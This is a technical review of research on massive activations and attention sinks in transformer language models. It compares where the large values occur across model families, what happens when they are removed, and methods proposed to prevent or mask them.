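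Within each Llama generation, the values appear later in larger models. In Llama 3 this mostly reflects the greater number of layers, since the values first appear about 5 or 6% of the way through all three models. That is layer 2 of 32 in the 8B model, layer 4 of 80 in the 70B model and layer 6 of 126 in the 405B model.

### LLaMA-2-13B: the starting token alone

LLaMA-2-13B has exactly two massive activations in every text, both on the starting token. Over 100 texts, Sun, Chen and colleagues measured averages of −1,277.5 at coordinate 2100 (standard deviation 14.6) and −787.8 at coordinate 4743 (standard deviation 8.0). Each standard deviation is about 1% of the size of its mean, compared with 5.5% in LLaMA-2-7B.

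The values are probably steadier because of where they occur. A starting token's vector depends only on which token it is, so the 1% variation must come from the different first words of the 100 texts. In LLaMA-2-7B, the largest values are very probably on the first full stop or newline, whose vector also depends on the text before it.

Nearly every token in the vocabulary develops massive activations in the first position, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found for LLaMA-2-7B.

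LLaMA-2-13B depends on its two massive activations as heavily as LLaMA-2-7B depends on its four. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero after layer 4, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729 on WikiText, and from about 7.2 to 5,526 and 4,759 on two other datasets. Replacing them with their averages left all three figures unchanged. However, as in LLaMA-2-7B, setting them to zero also makes the starting token's other activations much larger after normalisation, so the missing constant may not be the only cause of the rise in perplexity.

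An earlier finding about LLaMA-2-13B largely avoids this problem. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues reported that the model has an unusual weight in its normalisation layers and that setting that weight to zero severely damages the model. Sun, Chen and colleagues noticed that this weight belongs to coordinate 2100.

With 5,120 coordinates, the starting token has a root mean square of about 21.0. After division by this number and multiplication by the learned scales, its two large entries are

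$$\bar{x}_{2100} \approx -60.9\, g_{2100}, \qquad \bar{x}_{4743} \approx -37.6\, g_{4743}.$$

Setting $g_{2100}$ to zero removes the first entry but leaves the root mean square at 21.0, because the division comes before the multiplication by $g$. An ordinary entry of 0.4 still becomes about 0.019, so the damage can't come from the starting token's ordinary entries becoming large. It could still come partly from other tokens, since the scale applies to coordinate 2100 on every token. That coordinate is not an outlier feature, so its values on ordinary tokens are mostly small, but a very large scale could make even small values important.

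### LLaMA-2-70B and Llama 3

In LLaMA-2-70B, massive activations can also occur on the digits "0" and "2", but only in certain contexts such as dates and years. In Sun, Chen and colleagues' example, a copyright notice containing the year 2024, they occurred on the first word and on a "2", and attention in layers 10, 40 and 60 concentrated on those two tokens. The two commas before the year had no massive activations, although commas do in other texts. So in this model, a token's identity is not enough to predict whether it will have them.

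In Llama-3-8B, Oh and colleagues found massive activations on the starting token but none on full stops. In *PrefixQuant*, which presents a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) also found extreme values only on the initial token.

The two papers seem to disagree about Llama-3-70B. Oh and colleagues describe it as very similar to the 8B model, whereas Chen and colleagues list the comma and the space among its tokens with extreme values. Oh and colleagues appear to have used the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", which has no comma, so they couldn't have seen massive activations on one.

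The findings for LLaMA-2-13B are harder to reconcile. In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only on the starting token, but Chen and colleagues list "the" and the full stop for this model. Chen and colleagues count a token as an outlier if its largest absolute value is more than 64 times the median of these largest values over all tokens. They also apply this test inside the feed-forward blocks, to the inputs to the down-projection. A token could meet the threshold there without having a massive activation in the residual stream, so their list does not show that the 2024 result is wrong.

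### The coordinate that Mistral and Mixtral share

Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B both have massive activations at coordinate 2070. Sun, Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that Mistral's developers may have made Mixtral by fine-tuning Mistral-7B. The reasoning is sound because the order of coordinates in a transformer is arbitrary. Shuffling the coordinates and rearranging the weights to match leaves the model's output unchanged. Two models trained from different random starting points would therefore share a massive activation coordinate only by chance, and LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B do not share one. If Mistral and Mixtral were unrelated, the chance that Mistral's coordinate would match one of Mixtral's two massive activation coordinates would be about 1 in 2,000.

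The neurons that write the values also match. Oh and colleagues found that neuron 7310 in layer 2 has the largest output for a BOS token in both models. The order of neurons is as arbitrary as the order of coordinates, so both matches are even less likely to be due to chance.

Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has eight feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that chooses two of them for each token. In layer 2, the router gives almost all its weight for a BOS token to one expert, which Oh and colleagues number 4 and which contains neuron 7310. The router reads the token's vector before the expert changes it, so the BOS token must be recognisable before it has any massive activations.

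Mistral-7B loses much of its accuracy without its top five neurons. Mixtral's accuracy also falls considerably, but the model does not break down completely even when Oh and colleagues remove the top 50 neurons from expert 4. They changed only that expert, so the other expert the router selects could still contribute.

Mixtral also seems not to follow the fixed ratios that Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in Llama and Qwen models. The four largest values in its hidden state from the 2024 paper are 7,100, 5,296, 1,014.5 and 467.8. If these belong to two tokens with two values each, no pairing gives equal ratios. Pairing the larger two and the smaller two gives ratios of 1.34 and 2.17, whereas the same calculation for LLaMA-2-7B gives 1.69 and 1.68.

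The difference may have little effect on the attention heads. If the signs agree, ratios of 1.34 and 2.17 give directions about 12 degrees apart, so the two tokens would be similar after normalisation. A mixture of experts could produce unequal ratios if the second expert differed between tokens. But the values come from a single hidden state, and the paper does not list which token each belongs to, so this is a guess.

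### Three classes of placement

Sun, Chen and colleagues sort language models into three classes according to which tokens have massive activations:

- **The starting token only:** LLaMA-2-13B, GPT-2 and MPT, a model family from the company MosaicML.
- **The starting token and the first full stop or newline:** LLaMA-2-7B and its chat version.
- **The starting token, delimiters and certain words with little meaning, such as "and", "from" and "of":** LLaMA-2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Microsoft's Phi-2.

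Their explanation for the full stops and newlines in LLaMA-2-7B extends to words such as "of". The model can store a constant there because losing the information in "of" does little harm, whereas losing a name could make the rest of a sentence hard to predict. The digits in LLaMA-2-70B fit this explanation too, because LLaMA-2's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits and the first "2" of a recent year is easy to guess.

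Later work found similar tokens in other models. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, Chen and colleagues list the newline, the full stop and the word "to". *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports attention sinks on the first token, on punctuation and on words such as "the", "is", "of" and "in". Attention sinks need not have massive activations, but these are the kinds of words we would expect from the explanation.

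However, low meaning can't explain the massive activations on the starting token, which appear whether that token is "the" or "Shakespeare". It also doesn't predict which class a model will belong to. Meta trained the three LLaMA-2 models on the same data, yet each is in a different class. Size doesn't explain this either, because the 13B model has massive activations on fewer kinds of token than both the smaller and the larger model.

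Even tokens with little meaning usually do not have massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in texts of 4,096 tokens, the delimiters and words with massive activations in Mixtral were mostly near the beginning. Chen and colleagues also observed that a word can have extreme values near the beginning of a text and ordinary ones later.

Chen and colleagues used this pattern to keep extreme values out of the text. They counted which tokens, other than the starting token, most often had extreme values and placed these in front of every text, followed by a BOS token. For LLaMA-2-7B, they added a full stop, a newline and a BOS token, and extreme values then appeared only on the added full stop and newline.

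The method works because the added tokens are always the same, so the model can process them once at full precision, store their keys and values, and reuse these for every text. In Llama-3-8B, a BOS token is enough. With 4-bit weights and activations, adding it reduced perplexity from 11.70 to 7.53.

The success of this method suggests that having little meaning only makes a token a candidate for massive activations. Whether the token develops them also depends on what came before it, as with the later full stops in LLaMA-2-7B. The same is probably true in Mistral and Mixtral, although their limit is higher than one delimiter with massive activations per text.

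### The effect of a BOS token

Many tokenizers can add a BOS token to the front of every text. Sun, Chen and colleagues turned this option off in their main experiments, then repeated some with it on. In LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, the massive activations stayed in the same positions, with the BOS token now first. In Mixtral, some massive activations moved to the BOS token from other positions.

Oh and colleagues also inserted the BOS token in the middle or at the end of a short prompt. The table shows which tokens had massive activations.

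| Model | No BOS token | BOS token first | BOS token after the first full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | First word, first full stop | BOS, first full stop | First word, first full stop |
| LLaMA-2-13B | First word | BOS | First word |
| Llama-3-8B | First word | BOS | First word, BOS |
| Mistral-7B | First full stop | BOS | First full stop, BOS |
| Mixtral-8x7B | First full stop | BOS | First full stop, BOS |

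In LLaMA-2, a BOS token, like any other word, develops massive activations only in first position. In Mistral and Mixtral, the token's identity matters more than its position, since BOS develops them in any position, while the ordinary word "Summer" does not develop them even in first position. In Llama-3-8B, both matter. The size of the values on its BOS token varies with position, but the token attracts attention in a similar way in any position.

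Training could explain the behaviour of Mistral and Mixtral. If every training text began with a BOS token, an ordinary word never came first, and the models could learn to recognise the BOS token itself. The small models that Barbero and colleagues trained in this way lost their attention sinks when the BOS token was missing. Mistral without a BOS token may similarly use the first full stop instead, but none of these experiments tested Mistral's training directly.

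The results for Mistral and Mixtral without a BOS token contradict those of Sun, Chen and colleagues, who list the starting token among those with massive activations in both models. Oh and colleagues note the contradiction for Mistral, but their own paper isn't fully consistent. In a separate analysis of attention in the first eight layers, they name both "Summer" and the first full stop as sink tokens in Mistral and Mixtral. They used very few prompts, so it is also possible that only some words trigger massive activations in first position. Testing every token in the vocabulary in that position, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues did for Llama and Qwen models, would settle the question.

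Ministral-3-3B, a newer model from Mistral, behaves more like LLaMA-2 in this respect. When Mao and colleagues gave it sequences of random tokens without a BOS token, the average output of its step-up block for the starting token contained very large values. Responding only to the BOS token is therefore not a general feature of Mistral's models.

With a BOS token at the start of the prompt, the first full stop in Mistral-7B loses its massive activations, at least in the short prompt that Oh and colleagues used. Mistral's place in the third class may therefore partly reflect the fact that Sun, Chen and colleagues turned off the BOS option, which many users leave on. It helps to check this setting before comparing measurements of massive activations.

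*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes that open models handle the BOS token inconsistently, and compares models trained with and without one. In the longer of two training runs, accuracy averaged over six language tests was 58.1% with a BOS token and 58.2% without. Using a BOS token thus makes little difference to performance, so developers have no strong reason to agree on a convention, even though the choice can change which tokens have massive activations.

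### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning is the usual way to turn a pretrained language model into a chatbot. It trains the model further on examples of requests and good responses. Sun, Chen and colleagues compared the LLaMA-2 and Mistral models before and after this step. The massive activations kept roughly the same sizes and positions, except in Mixtral, where they disappeared from the newline token.

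The neurons responsible for the values also change little with tuning. Oh and colleagues list the five neurons with the largest outputs in the step-up block before and after tuning. In LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Llama-3-70B, the five stay the same and in the same order. In Llama-3-8B, the last two swap places. Mistral-7B and Mixtral each keep four of their five, and Mixtral's also change order, which may be related to the change at the newline.

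Heavier fine-tuning doesn't necessarily replace these neurons either. Mao and colleagues identified two in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-8B, 2427 and 198, which are also the top two in Llama-3-8B.

The tuned models remain just as dependent on these neurons, unless the training discourages it. Oh and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on instruction data by freezing the original weights and training only small matrices added to them. They also tuned a second version of each model the same way but with MacDrop, which sets random parts of the top five neurons' gate and up rows to zero during training, starting with 80% of the entries and gradually reducing the share to none. They then removed the top three neurons from the finished models and measured average accuracy on five tests.

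| Model and tuning method | Top three neurons removed, ordinary tuning | Top three neurons removed, tuning with MacDrop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LoRA | 40.4% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, DoRA | 40.3% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B, LoRA | 55.9% | 67.2% |
| Mistral-7B, DoRA | 56.4% | 73.3% |

LoRA is the standard method of training small added matrices, and DoRA is a variant that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. With all neurons in place, Llama-3-8B tuned with DoRA scored 76.1% without MacDrop and 76.4% with it, so MacDrop did not reduce accuracy. Fine-tuning for 579 steps removed most of the model's dependence on three neurons that were essential after pretraining. The accuracy figures do not show how this happened. The added matrices may have caused other neurons to produce the massive activations, or the later layers may have adapted to work without them.

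## Gemma, Falcon, OPT and others: models in which removing the large values does little harm

Sun, Chen and colleagues called massive activations "indispensable bias terms" in language models, but they tested the effect of removing them only in LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, where performance collapsed. Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 models, one of which, OLMo-2-7B, has no massive activations. In eight of the other 17, setting the massive activations to zero raised perplexity by less than 30% on every dataset.

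Thirteen of the models have gated feed-forward blocks, as LLaMA-2 does. These are three Llama models, six of Google's Gemma models, Mistral-7B, Microsoft's Phi-4, and OLMo-7B and OLMo-2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. The five without gates are GPT-2, Phi-2, Meta's OPT-6.7B, and Falcon-7B and Falcon-2-11B from the Technology Innovation Institute.

Owen and colleagues, as in the original experiment, set the values to zero or to their mean once, where they first appear, but used separate means for starting tokens and later tokens. They ran each model with and without a BOS token and measured harm only by perplexity, omitting the original experiment's accuracy tests. The table shows results for seven of the models, run with a BOS token.

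| Model | Gated | WikiText perplexity, unchanged → zeroed | PG-19 perplexity, unchanged → zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 4.99 → 26 million | 8.47 → 29 million |
| OLMo-7B | Yes | 7.14 → 15,550 | 10.29 → 7,573 |
| Falcon-7B | No | 10.89 → 109.65 | 22.07 → 167.36 |
| Falcon-2-11B | No | 4.91 → 5.28 | 9.87 → 11.86 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 6.08 → 6.23 | 9.63 → 10.04 |
| GPT-2 | No | 30.42 → 30.57 | 53.72 → 53.85 |
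| OPT-6.7B | No | 10.99 → 10.99 | 13.49 → 13.48 |

Setting the values to their mean changed none of these figures by more than 0.02. Without the BOS token, the pattern was similar, and Falcon-7B's WikiText perplexity rose to 117 instead of 110.

Removing the large values is not quite harmless for Falcon-2-11B, whose perplexity on PG-19, a collection of books, rises by 20%. OPT-6.7B is the clearest example of a model that barely changes. Phi-2 also barely changes, but its WikiText perplexity is 64 before any intervention, twice that of the much smaller GPT-2. The test texts were 4,096 tokens long, double the length Phi-2 was trained on, so the model was probably working badly from the start. Falcon-7B was also trained on 2,048-token texts, which may have raised its baseline too. Neither group tested removal on MPT-7B.

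### Gemma and the BOS token

Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have massive activations only when a BOS token precedes the text. The three Gemma-3 models have them either way, but the activations are much smaller without the token. All six models also have higher perplexity on WikiText without it.

| Model | BOS token, unchanged | BOS token, values zeroed | No BOS token, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
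| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 3.11 × 10⁸ |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 57.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 122.60 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 | 11.67 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 | 8.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 14.35 |

Guessing uniformly over Gemma-7B's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 256,000. The two enormous figures for this model therefore mean that it assigns high probability to wrong tokens rather than spreading probability evenly.

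Gemma-7B also develops its massive activations in an unusual way. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, its token vectors are already long after the embedding layer. The BOS token's vector then stays long while the model shortens the others, which it lengthens again in the late layers. Owen and colleagues found that Gemma-7B's largest activation rises sharply in the last layer, where most models' largest activations shrink.

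If the BOS token mattered only because it holds massive activations, zeroing them should do about as much damage as leaving the token out. In Gemma-2-9B, zeroing them does little harm but leaving out the token does much more, so either the token contributes something else or later layers restore the values. Gemma-3-4B shows the reverse. Without a BOS token it still has massive activations elsewhere, and zeroing those raises its perplexity from 8.47 to 267.

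### What separates the models

Owen and colleagues found only a weak link between how the largest activation changes with depth and how much harm removing the massive activations does. The harm tends to be greater when the largest activation rises steeply in the first few layers, stays almost constant through the middle and falls steeply at the end, as in LLaMA-2-7B. In Falcon-7B the rise and fall are large but slightly more gradual, and the harm is moderate. In Falcon-2-11B the largest activation climbs in several steps through the intermediate layers, and the harm is small. Gemma-7B is an exception, because its performance collapses despite the jump in its last layer. Owen and colleagues conclude that they have no clear indicator of which massive activations matter.

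Gating does not explain the difference between models either. All six models whose perplexity rose more than a hundredfold have gated feed-forward blocks, but so do Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B, which hardly changed. Falcon-7B, which is also little harmed, has no gate, but neither does Pythia-160M. When Fahradyan and colleagues zeroed the six largest activations in Pythia-160M, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 41% to 21%, while zeroing six random activations left it at 41%.

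The type of normalisation is also a poor guide to whether removing the large values harms a model. Li's suggestion that LayerNorm models have no comparably fragile channel fits GPT-2, OPT-6.7B and Falcon-2-11B. But OLMo-7B collapses after the removal even though it uses LayerNorm, in a version without learned scales, and Phi-4 does not collapse even though it uses RMSNorm.

A more promising explanation is that zeroing the values once removes only what the model has written so far. In LLaMA-2-7B, a single block writes nearly all of each large value, so later blocks don't replace what was removed. Suppose a value instead grows by 100 in each of ten layers. It passes the first threshold after the second layer, and zeroing it there removes 200 of an eventual 1,000. If the later blocks still add their share, the value reaches 800, and normalisation removes most of the difference. The values in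 OPT and Phi-2 do grow gradually over many layers.

Results from GPT-2 support this reading. Its perplexity barely changed in Owen and colleagues' test but rose to about 4,000 when Li clamped the three massive coordinates at every layer, although the clamping also affected ordinary tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* provides more direct evidence from Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, whose massive activations develop in more than one stage. Removing the feed-forward output to the BOS token at one stage only partly reversed the compression of the hidden state, but removing it at every stage reversed the compression completely.

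Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-4B don't fit this explanation well. Their largest activations grow from layer to layer, but a single intervention still multiplies their perplexity by 13 and 25 respectively. Perhaps their later blocks write more only if the early value is already in place. The thresholds could also matter, because the experiment zeroes only values that meet the definition. A coordinate at 900 times the median stays, and it may be enough to keep the rest of the token's vector small after normalisation.

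The survey therefore shows that zeroing massive activations in one hidden state does not always break a model. The eight models that tolerated this might still fail if the values were removed in every layer. Zeroing them after each layer, on the affected tokens only, would test that.

### Gemma 3, gpt-oss and other recent models

Massive activations remain common in newer models. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models and training checkpoints from eight families on 5,000 texts. Twenty met the definition of massive activations, and the four that did not are all Qwen models.

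One of those failures probably depends on how they applied the definition. They compare each value with the median of its own token rather than the median of the whole hidden state. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest value is 7,968 and its token's median is 13.9, a ratio of 573. But the top 10% mark in the same table is 1.37, presumably over all tokens. If so, the median of the whole hidden state is below 1.37, and the ratio is above 5,800.

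The largest values vary widely in size, even within one family. In the layers that Chen and colleagues tabulate, they reach 1,656 in Gemma-2-9B, 157,696 in Gemma-2-27B, 245,760 in Gemma-3-4B and 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B. Size is a poor guide to importance, since setting Gemma-3-12B's large values to zero does little harm even though they exceed the range of the float16 format, while LLaMA-2-7B fails when values of about 2,600 are set to zero.

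Gemma-2 and Gemma-3 normalise each block's output as well as its input. This limits the amount a block can add to any coordinate to $\sqrt{d}$ times the learned scale, or about 51 times the scale in Gemma-3-4B. An activation can therefore reach 245,760 only if the scales are very large, many blocks contribute, or both. This fits an earlier analysis, cited by Owen and colleagues, that traced Gemma-3's overflow to output normalisation. OLMo-2-7B normalises only the outputs and has no massive activations, so output normalisation alone does not determine whether they form.

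Massive activations also appear in different places than in LLaMA-2. In Falcon-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, Owen and colleagues found them on ordinary words, such as "polished", "mass" and "cold". These words carry plenty of meaning, so the idea that models store constants on tokens whose content can be overwritten without harm does not explain these activations.

*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) offers indirect evidence that the values in Gemma-3 also vary with the text. It extracts a direction for negation by contrasting a model's vectors for negated and affirmative sentences at a chosen layer and token position. In each Gemma-3 model, a single coordinate dominates this direction (coordinate 1038 in the 1B model, 443 in the 4B and 2339 in the 12B). In the two larger models, it accounts for 84 to 93% of the direction's squared length. A value that was the same in every sentence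 would cancel out, so the value at this coordinate must differ between the two sets of sentences. The paper found no comparable coordinate in the Qwen and Llama models it tested.

The variation seems to have little to do with negation. Removing the coordinate from the direction, then restoring the direction's length, changed how often the direction flipped a translation's meaning by less than one percentage point on average. The variation does have some effect on prediction, though. When Owen and colleagues set Gemma-3-12B's massive activations to their means without a BOS token, perplexity on C4 rose from 24.91 to 26.75, one of the largest increases this substitution caused in any model.

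OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have massive activations on the BOS token, even though each attention head has a learned sink score that absorbs surplus attention without directing it to any token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* hypothesises that the large values persist because this learned sink has no value vector and so cannot add a constant to the head's output. If correct, this would favour the view that sinks act as biases over the view that they exist only to store surplus attention.

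Chen and colleagues measured values of up to 43,008 in the residual stream of gpt-oss-20b. These values rise suddenly and then stay high. Owen and colleagues associate this pattern with harm from zeroing, so zeroing the values in gpt-oss-20b would be a good test of that association. The model's largest activation is in the output of a feed-forward block. A block's output can be larger in magnitude than the stream both before and after the block only if the stream changes sign at that coordinate, which would happen if a late block cancelled a massive activation and slightly overshot.

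### Remedies in GPT-2 and a Llama-style model

Owen and colleagues also trained models from scratch to see whether they could prevent massive activations. They trained a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 50 billion tokens and a Llama-style model with about one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. For both models, they placed a BOS token before every document.

They first added an extra learned key and value to each head (KV bias), as Sun, Chen and colleagues had done in GPT-2. This again shrank the large values in GPT-2, but the model did consistently worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. Sun, Chen and colleagues had compared only perplexity and found that it did not get worse. In the Llama-style model the large values stayed, and attention moved to the extra key in layers 3 to 6 and then returned to the BOS token.

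They tried two other remedies on the Llama-style model only. Target Variance Rescaling (TVR) rescales the weights during training to keep their variance near a chosen value. Dynamic Tanh (DyT) replaces each normalisation layer with a function, $\tanh(\alpha x)$, that squashes each coordinate separately. The accuracies in the table are averages over seven tests.

| Llama-style model | Largest activation | Median | Ratio | Accuracy |
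|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1,416 | 0.8 | 1,770 | 50.3% |
| KV bias | 1,512 | 3.1 | 490 | 49.6% |
| TVR | 235 | 0.2 | 1,180 | 52.5% |
| DyT | 47 | 1.8 | 26 | 49.9% |
| KV bias and TVR | 158 | 0.7 | 230 | 52.0% |
| DyT and TVR | 45 | 1.3 | 35 | 50.3% |

The definition has a weakness, since the ratio depends on the median as well as the largest value. Owen and colleagues count KV bias as a failure, although its ratio of 490 is well below 1,000. The ratio fell because the median rose, even though the largest value grew slightly. TVR cut the largest value by a factor of six, but that value still meets the definition because the median fell too.

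DyT's success makes sense because, unlike in RMSNorm, one huge coordinate does not shrink the others. With $\alpha = 1$, inputs of 3 and 3,000 both produce outputs close to 1, so a model gains almost nothing from the larger value. The accuracy differences between DyT and the unchanged model are too small to show much about which is more accurate.

Attention still concentrated on a few tokens under every remedy, though less so with DyT. A model can therefore learn to work without massive activations and still keep its attention sinks. But it may not do so on its own. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models with 160 and 290 million parameters had a separate, protected channel for their answers, and massive activations formed in that channel instead.

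## Qwen3 and models that mix linear with full attention

Qwen3, a family of language models that Alibaba released in 2025, puts no BOS token before the text, so its first token is the first word or fragment of the text. The massive activations on that token therefore can't come from one fixed embedding. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* traces how they form in Qwen3-4B and argues that they make attention too rigid. Some newer models, including Qwen3.5, use ordinary softmax attention in only a minority of their layers. Their large values tend to peak just before each softmax layer, which is a clue to their purpose.

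### First position without a BOS token

The vocabulary test by Sun, Canziani and colleagues gave the same result for Qwen3 as for LLaMA-2-7B, probably again because the first token can attend only to itself. Kiya and colleagues also ran their 16th-token experiment on Qwen2-7B, an older model that has no BOS token either. When they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself, it developed massive activations and became a sink in 51% of attention heads, up from none. In the unchanged model, the first token was a sink in 82% of heads.

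*What Makes Position Zero Special?* points out that attending only to itself also makes a token's attention output longer, because averaging vectors that point in different directions shortens the result. Suppose every value vector has length 1 and a component $\alpha$ along a shared direction, and is otherwise random. If a token gives weight $p_i$ to token $i$, the expected squared length of its attention output is

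$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2 .$$

For the first token, the sum of squared weights and the whole expression both equal 1. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over 64 tokens, the sum is 1/64. The next RMSNorm removes differences in overall length, but only after the attention output has been added to the residual stream, and a longer output changes the stream's direction more.

In Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, the first attention block's output has an average length of 0.87 for the first token, 0.82 for the second and 0.61 for the 33rd. In Llama-3.2-1B, the lengths for the first two tokens differ by 0.01. Length alone could hardly distinguish those two tokens, so the direction of the output probably matters more.

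Leaving out the BOS token seems to delay the sink but not prevent it. The same paper trained models of about a billion parameters with and without one. After 20 billion tokens of training, the first token was a sink in 36% of heads with a BOS token and 10% without, and after 100 billion, in 77% and 80%. The paper's explanation is that an ordinary first word must also help predict the second word, which interferes with turning its vector into a constant, while a BOS token only has to predict how texts usually begin.

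### Layer 7 of Qwen3-4B

In Qwen3-4B, massive activations appear in the feed-forward block of layer 7 of 36. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* doesn't say whether it numbers layers from 0 or 1, but its figures for Mistral-7B (layer 2) and Qwen2.5-32B (layer 5) match those of other studies when counted from 1. Massive activations also emerge at layer 7 in Qwen3-8B and at layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B.

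The paper gives layer 6 for the base Llama-3.1-8B and layer 7 for the instruction-tuned version. These figures are harder to accept because *What Makes Position Zero Special?* found that the first token's vector in the base model is already long and nearly fixed in direction after two layers.

Two steps produce the massive activations in Qwen3-4B, the first of which is the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block. Up to layer 6, the first token's vector is about as long as other tokens' vectors after this normalisation, but in layer 7 it is much longer. RMSNorm gives all vectors the same length before it applies the learned scales, so the difference must come from the scales. The researchers confirmed that an unusually large share of the first token's squared length lies in the coordinates with the largest scales.

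The feed-forward block then concentrates the vector in a few coordinates. To measure this, they calculated

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i^2}{\sum_j h_j^2}\right)^2,$$

which is $1/d$ if all entries are the same size and 1 if only one entry is non-zero. The gap in $C$ between the first token and the others was largest at layer 7 after each of the block's three matrices. This fits the amplifier in LLaMA-2-7B and the similar mechanism that Mao and colleagues found in two older Qwen models.

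With the RMSNorm removed from layer 7, massive activations still formed and lasted, but they were much smaller. This does not isolate the effect of the learned scales, because removing the norm also changes the length of the feed-forward block's input, and the block's output depends on roughly the square of that length. With the feed-forward block removed instead, large values still appeared in the middle layers and then faded. Other blocks must have produced them, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that massive activations emerge at a single layer.

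In the intact model, the first token's vector hardly changes after layer 7. Its length stays nearly constant through the middle layers, and its direction is almost the same for different inputs. The researchers tried questions, mathematics, logic problems and open-ended text, ranging from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens. Since later tokens cannot affect the first token's vector, these inputs tested only the effect of changing the first token, which the vocabulary test covers far more thoroughly. Massive activations appear on the first token again in the last two layers, and the researchers do not explain why.

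### The case that constancy is a cost

The paper argues that the first token's fixed key makes attention patterns more alike across inputs and less able to adapt to context. The bias interpretation of LLaMA-2-7B also starts from this fixed key but treats the constant as useful. Attention can still adapt when the key is fixed, because the queries depend on the text. For example, one head in LLaMA-2-7B is active only on computer code.

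The proposed remedy, WeMask, zeroes some coordinates of the first token's input to the attention blocks. In each layer after the massive activations emerge, it selects the coordinates with the largest learned scales in the RMSNorm before attention. The mask rate is the share of coordinates selected, so a 10% rate masks 256 of Qwen3-4B's 2,560 coordinates. For the mathematics and safety tests, the researchers applied the mask at inference in only one layer.

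The baseline in the table is Qwen3-4B after ordinary fine-tuning. The first two columns are averages over five tests of knowledge and reasoning. GSM8K contains school math problems, and XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests.

| Mask rate | Five tests, masked only when running | Five tests, masked in fine-tuning too | GSM8K, masked only when running | XSTest, masked only when running |
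|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.43% | 64.43% | 20.26% | 66.22% |
| 10% | 64.91% | 64.92% | 21.96% | 67.18% |
| 30% | 64.88% | 64.73% | 22.01% | 67.78% |
| 50% | 64.74% | 64.76% | 21.38% | 73.78% |
| 70% | 64.63% | 64.88% | 22.08% | 74.00% |
| 100% | 37.89% | 62.24% | 20.89% | 79.78% |

The gains on the five tests are at most half a percentage point. On AIME competition problems from 2022 to 2024, the best score with masking only at run time was 7.61%, compared with 5.92%, but both scores have standard deviations above 2 points. The improvement on XSTest is much larger. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, masking raised the AIME score from 7.40% to 9.27% but slightly lowered the score on another mathematics test, MATH-500.

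Results on other models are mixed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, masking only at inference slightly lowered all five scores. Fine-tuning with the mask raised that model's average from 64.2% to 64.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 72.7% to 73.4%.

The paper concludes that weakening the sink helps and removing it hurts. Attention maps with the mask show a weaker sink, and the last row of the table shows the damage from blanking the first token's attention input completely. But when the model could adapt to this during fine-tuning, it lost only about two points on the five tests, so much of the damage comes from making the change without letting the model adapt. Full masking did no harm on GSM8K and XSTest, presumably because it affected only one layer, but fine-tuning with full masking lowered the GSM8K score to 14.59%.

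Comparisons with other masks raise doubts about why WeMask works. Masking the coordinates with the largest activations reduced accuracy on PIQA, where each question has two possible answers, from 80.3% to 49.2%, which is no better than guessing. Masking random coordinates reduced it to 56.0%, while WeMask at a rate of 50% raised it from 80.3% to 81.0%.

If WeMask had blanked the coordinates that hold the massive activations, it should have done similar damage. The massive activations are therefore probably in coordinates with small learned scales, which WeMask leaves alone even at a masking rate of 70%. In that case, the method mostly removes the first token's ordinary contents and makes its vector more constant, which is the opposite of what the paper intends. A list of the masked coordinates would show whether this is right.

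### Linear attention and hybrid models

Softmax attention, or full attention, compares every token with all earlier ones, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention replaces these comparisons with a memory of fixed size. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value as usual (here as row vectors), then updates a matrix $S$ and reads from it:

$$S_t = F_t S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t, \qquad o_t = q_t S_t ,$$

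where $F_t$ determines how much of the old memory survives. The cost per token stays the same however long the text is. Linear attention has no softmax, so a head doesn't have to distribute a total weight of one. Its weakness is that a fixed-size memory loses details, and many recent models therefore keep full attention in some layers.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* studied such hybrids with 24 layers and either 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The hybrids use five kinds of linear attention: RetNet, HGRN, GLA, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. A ratio of 12:1 means one layer in 12 uses full attention. For each of 500 texts, the researchers found the token that received the most attention in the full-attention layers, usually the first token, and recorded its largest activation after every layer.

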